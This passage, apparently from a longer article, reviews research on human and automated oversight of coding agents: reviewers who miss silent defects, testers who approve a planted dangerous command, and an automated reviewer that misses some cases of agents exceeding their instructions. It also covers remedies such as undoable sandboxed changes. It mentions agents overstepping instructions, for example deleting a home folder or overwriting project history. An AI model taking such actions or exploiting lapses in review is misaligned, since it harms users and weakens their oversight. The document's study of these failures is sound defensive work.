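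People also need to know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke a requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent, with rates ranging from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. Their confidence was nearly the same whether or not they fixed the defect. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale when they did and 4.12 when they didn't. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix.

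Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in 5 of those. In one task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied finished code and didn't test any explanations. Still, their results suggest that a useful explanation should include what the tests don't cover, such as refunds, so that people know where to look. Telling these participants only that all tests pass would have reassured them.

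### Ninety-nine harmless actions

A person who checks every action will approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's earlier post on the automated reviewer gave the figure as 93 percent. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

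Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding job to find out whether people were still paying attention to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

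These results support a change Anthropic was making to its own product. The testers judged commands, not explanations of consequences, and none of their own files were at risk. Part of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who don't read the prompts get there faster, but even the early rate is worryingly low.

Arbital uses the term "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" for a situation in which an AI is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, and its user has stopped expecting mistakes. A better agent can then lead to more harm. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful actions in every 100, and an alert user stops 80 percent of them, so 2 get through. A better agent proposes only 3, but its user has relaxed and stops 5 percent of them, so 2.85 get through. The agent has to improve much more before the user is as safe as before.

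Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to fix this. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per request with the consequence statement, so reviewing 100 actions would take about 55 minutes. If one of those actions is harmful, a reviewer who performs like the volunteers will reject about 14 harmless ones. About 19 of every 20 rejections would be mistakes, which gives the reviewer a good reason to become more lenient.

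A visible mistake may restore attention only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include warning the user about an unexpected effect. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups.

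As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work when a mistake develops slowly, but not when a single command deletes the home folder before the user can interrupt it.

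### Asking less, showing changes and allowing undo

One remedy is to ask people fewer, better-chosen questions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may think harder about plans, but they can also reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they want, so the difference doesn't prove that they are better at spotting harm in plans.

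An automated reviewer can check the agent's individual commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

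Users can also answer some permission questions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organizes permissions around everyday consequences, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. A person without a software background can decide whether an agent may delete files, even if they don't recognize the command `rm -rf`. When the system still has to prompt the user, it describes the action without recommending approval.

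Another remedy is to show people what changed instead of describing what a command is for. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts typically show the command, which may reveal little about its effects. A routine-looking command to build a program can run hidden code that reads the user's passwords and alters her settings. Their system, YoloFS, lets a command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files. The user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. In the tilde case, the list would show the home folder as deleted, whatever the agent had intended, and the user could discard the change.

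Reversibility can therefore partly replace explanation, because people don't have to predict an effect they can inspect and undo. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care whether an agent's action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of them, the agents saw the changes their commands had made, noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they remained provisional, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less attention from the user.

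The user still has to recognize a bad change before making it permanent. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the finished code in front of them and fixed fewer than half of the silent defects. An undo button therefore helps most with damage that is easy to see, such as a missing folder, and less with an error that nobody notices for months.

Some effects can't be held back for review. Once an agent has read a password and sent it to someone, restoring the files doesn't make the password secret again, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files. The same is true of publishing the report with forty names in it. The agent can draft the page, but the owner has to check it for the names before it goes live.

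If agents can undo most of their actions, people can save their attention for the rest. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include 8 that call for an explanation in advance. Reading those 8 explanations at 33 seconds each would take less than five minutes, compared with more than nine hours for all 1,000. But something has to identify those 8 actions first, and an action's description may not be enough to do so. For example, the command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not there is a recent copy to restore it from.
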